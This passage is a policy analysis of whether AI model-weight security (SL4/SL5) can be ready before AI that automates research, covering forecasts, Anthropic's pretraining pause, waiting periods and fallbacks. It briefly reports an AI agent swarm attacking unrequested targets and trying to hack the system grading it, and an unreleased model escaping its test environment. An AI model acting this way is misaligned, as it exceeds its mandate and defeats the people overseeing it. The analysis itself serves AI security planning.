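No law or contract yet sets a date for SL4 or SL5, so the only dates for high security come from plans. The SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029, and a secure facility begun in January 2027 would open in July 2029 if the work takes 30 months, as assumed earlier. In most of the forecasts below, AI that can take over AI research arrives before then, and a rival state would want such a model more than any other model.

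### Two calendars

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. That date is the early end of a range, not a central estimate, but it no longer looks extreme because the company announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research.

The central estimate of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, is that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

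Its main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. The group calculates from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. Its own model, fitted to the new figure, projects a median date of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and one based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

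These results support one another less than they seem to, because several depend on the same METR estimate, and METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3. The forecasts have also moved quickly, so they could move back. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August the most bullish member of the group still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

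Other people expect a longer wait. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030, and that many sceptics remain. Automated research would probably come before superintelligence, so using January 2030 for Patel's forecast makes the security plans look better than they should.

| Forecast | Date used here | If SL5 is ready in January 2029 | If SL5 is ready in July 2029 |
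|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early date | March 2027 | 22 months late | 28 months late |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | July 2027 | 18 months late | 24 months late |
| Extrapolation from employees' reports | July 2028 | 6 months late | 12 months late |
| The group's most bullish member, August 2026 | January 2029 | On time | 6 months late |
| Patel | January 2030 | 12 months early | 6 months early |

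At the 24 percent annual risk of theft used earlier, a company would have a 34 percent chance of losing a model during an 18-month gap, and a 42 percent chance over two years. The real risk could be higher, because states would try harder to steal a model that can do AI research.

A company has to start building a secure site before it knows which forecast is right. If the site opens a year early, the company has spent money sooner than it needed to, but if the site opens two years late, the model may already have been stolen. This uncertainty is a reason to start now, even for someone who thinks Patel's date is more likely.

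### Using AI to speed up security

Companies can use their own models to find and fix flaws faster than their security teams could alone. Anthropic already has an automated tool that finds jailbreaks in its misuse filters, and the same approach should work on much of the software that protects model weights.

Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software components with its own code, to make its weights harder to steal. Each outside component is code the company does not control and a possible way in for attackers. AI makes replacing these components more practical because it can write code quickly. But new code has its own flaws, and fewer people have examined it.

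AI helps attackers in the same way, so the outcome depends partly on whose model finds a flaw first. Suppose a company's software has 100 unknown flaws and its model finds 90, which the company fixes. An attacker whose model finds the same 90 has nothing left to exploit, but one with an equally good model that finds flaws independently would find nine of the remaining ten. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, so a company should search with several different models. It has an advantage if its best model is unreleased and it can read its own source code, but it loses that advantage if someone steals either.

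How quickly a company fixes a flaw after discovery matters too. If attackers need ten hours to work out how to exploit a known flaw, and the company takes five days to test and install a fix, the attackers have 110 hours to use the flaw. An AI system may write the fix in minutes, but someone still has to check that it does not break a training run.

Amodei regards Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. In September, he described a more worrying case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially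 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Swarms also make RAND's classes of attacker harder to apply, because those classes depend on the number of people involved. If agents let ten professionals do the work of 100, a criminal gang could attempt some operations that RAND expected only from states.

AI does much less to speed up the slowest parts of SL5. In the earlier example of a 30-month facility, site selection and design took eight months. If AI halved that time, a project begun in January 2027 would finish in March 2029 instead of July. The company would still have to pour concrete, wait for chips and vet its staff. AI can bring forward many of the software controls for SL4 but closes only a small part of the gap for SL5.

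### Anthropic's training delay

The alternative is to delay the models. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its next generation of models would need better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of Amodei's announcement. The pause was mainly meant to gain time to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". Amodei said the company acted on its own initiative, not in response to an incident or a credible suspicion of one. Johnson quotes him as saying the delay will continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic judges for itself whether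 it is satisfied, so outsiders cannot tell in advance what would end the delay.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, having already moved dozens. A hundred people working for six weeks provide about eleven and a half person-years. If a third of that went to security, Anthropic would gain nearly four person-years, enough to replace some software or tighten many access rules.

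Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the later training run should start with better methods. Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, while the AI Futures Project thinks it will make up nearly all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

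The six weeks and the two or three days measure different things. The next model's weights will exist about six weeks later than planned, so the security team has that much longer before anyone can steal them. But a thief who wants Anthropic's research methods has no reason to wait, because the research is continuing. The delay also doesn't protect Anthropic's existing models.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but it is only about 8 percent of an 18-month security gap. Three days is about half a percent of that gap.

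Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait as progress accelerated would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

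*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets similar results, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. However, the paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

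### How critics and rivals responded

Some critics thought Anthropic had given up almost nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Mowshowitz objects to the wider strategy of leading the race to raise everyone's safety standards, because it draws other companies into both races. He considers even the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

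A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need its computers for the later stages of training anyway. The question is reasonable because the company had released two new models on 9 November. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now embedded at Anthropic could help settle the question if they can see how the company uses its computers.

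Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. Under this plan, the United States would use the pause to seek an agreement with China. It would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it safely could. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

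Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. For security alone, Amodei's figure is about right, because two years would cover the whole gap under the AI Futures Project's forecast. But Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain that much time, and by Lifland's estimates even a 90-day wait would gain only about five months.

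OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's position over the year. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that two months later OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

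Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals a few hours after Amodei's November essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and become more capable. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay with its own next flagship model.

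If both companies had similar delays, neither would fall behind the other, but neither is obliged to keep delaying, and other developers could catch up. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have both continued to update their models frequently.

### Fallbacks for a model that arrives too early

If neither speeding up security nor slowing development is enough, a company may have a model that it cannot properly protect. It could then move the model to a small secure site, restrict its use, or decide not to train anything more capable.

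A small site is practical because running a finished model takes far less space and equipment than training one. Using a small site also lets a company keep fewer copies of the weights. Suppose a company keeps copies at 20 sites, each with the same independent risk of theft, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 24 percent. Keeping copies at only two of those sites would reduce that chance to 2.7 percent, even without better protection at either. The real reduction would be smaller, because some intruders and employees can reach every site through the same central systems.

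Moving a model to a secure site after training cannot undo an earlier theft. If the weights spend three months on an ordinary training network, the same annual risk implies about a 7 percent chance that someone steals them before the move. The secure site also has to be ready when training ends, so a company that wants this fallback in 2027 needs to start preparing the site now.

Companies already restrict the use of some models, although mostly for other reasons. Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

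Such restrictions reduce misuse and make it harder to train a copy of a model on its answers. They do little to stop a hacker from stealing the weights, because an unreleased model's weights are still on a server. To guard against theft, the company could encrypt the weights, store them offline and delete every other copy until a secure site was ready. The company couldn't use the model in the meantime, but this should be easier to accept than deleting a model that cost billions of dollars to train.

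Deciding not to train a model is the only option that creates no new weights to steal. It is also the hardest decision to make, because the company has to give up the model before it knows how capable the model would be. Training in stages would help, because the company could test the model after each stage and stop if its abilities were outpacing the available protection. Even then, the company would have to guard a partly trained model, and its research methods would remain exposed.

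### Whether partial security is worth having

Companies could complete many SL4 controls before 2029, even if SL5 is out of reach. Supporters argue that even an incomplete defence can be useful, because it makes attacks take more effort. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) offers some evidence, with early results suggesting that new defences cut the data copiers collect from the company's models by about 90 to 99 percent. Collecting as much data as before would then take 10 to 100 times the effort. Distillation is easier to obstruct than weight theft, but the same reasoning applies to both.

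On RAND's scale, an operation that only SL5 might stop can cost 100 times as much as one that SL4 should stop. A state that needed the more expensive kind for every AI company would probably have to choose which companies to attack.

Even delaying a theft can reduce the harm. If better security makes a theft take nine months longer, and capabilities double every four months, the frontier will advance almost fivefold in that time. The delay helps only if the intruder does not stay hidden and take newer models as well.

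The opposing view is that none of this matters once a model could give whoever has it a lead that nobody else can overcome. A state would readily spend $1 billion to get such a model, and a defence that stops every other attacker would not stop that state. Lifland and colleagues warn that if companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

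Partial security could even be harmful if it made a company overconfident. Suppose new controls halve the yearly chance of theft, so the company decides to keep a dangerous model on its ordinary network for two years instead of one. The total risk of theft would be about the same as before.

Which view is right depends on who would do the damage. Suppose ten groups want to steal a model and only two of them can mount a top-priority state operation. Stopping the other eight is very valuable if the danger is that any of the ten might use the model to make a biological weapon, but it achieves little if the danger is that one of the two strongest states might gain a decisive military advantage.

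If RAND's more pessimistic experts are right, waiting for SL5 would not make a decisive model safe from theft. Avoiding creating such a model, or limiting what a thief could do with it, would then make more sense. Chip controls are one way to limit a thief, since a state with a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies.

Partial security is worth having for today's models, which criminals, insiders and less capable states could also misuse, but it does not justify training a decisive model on the assumption that SL4 will protect it. How long partial security stays useful depends on which forecast is right. Anthropic aims to finish most of its current hardening work by July 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, a model that a top state would do almost anything to get may arrive only months later. If Patel is right, the improvements could be useful for two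 years or more.
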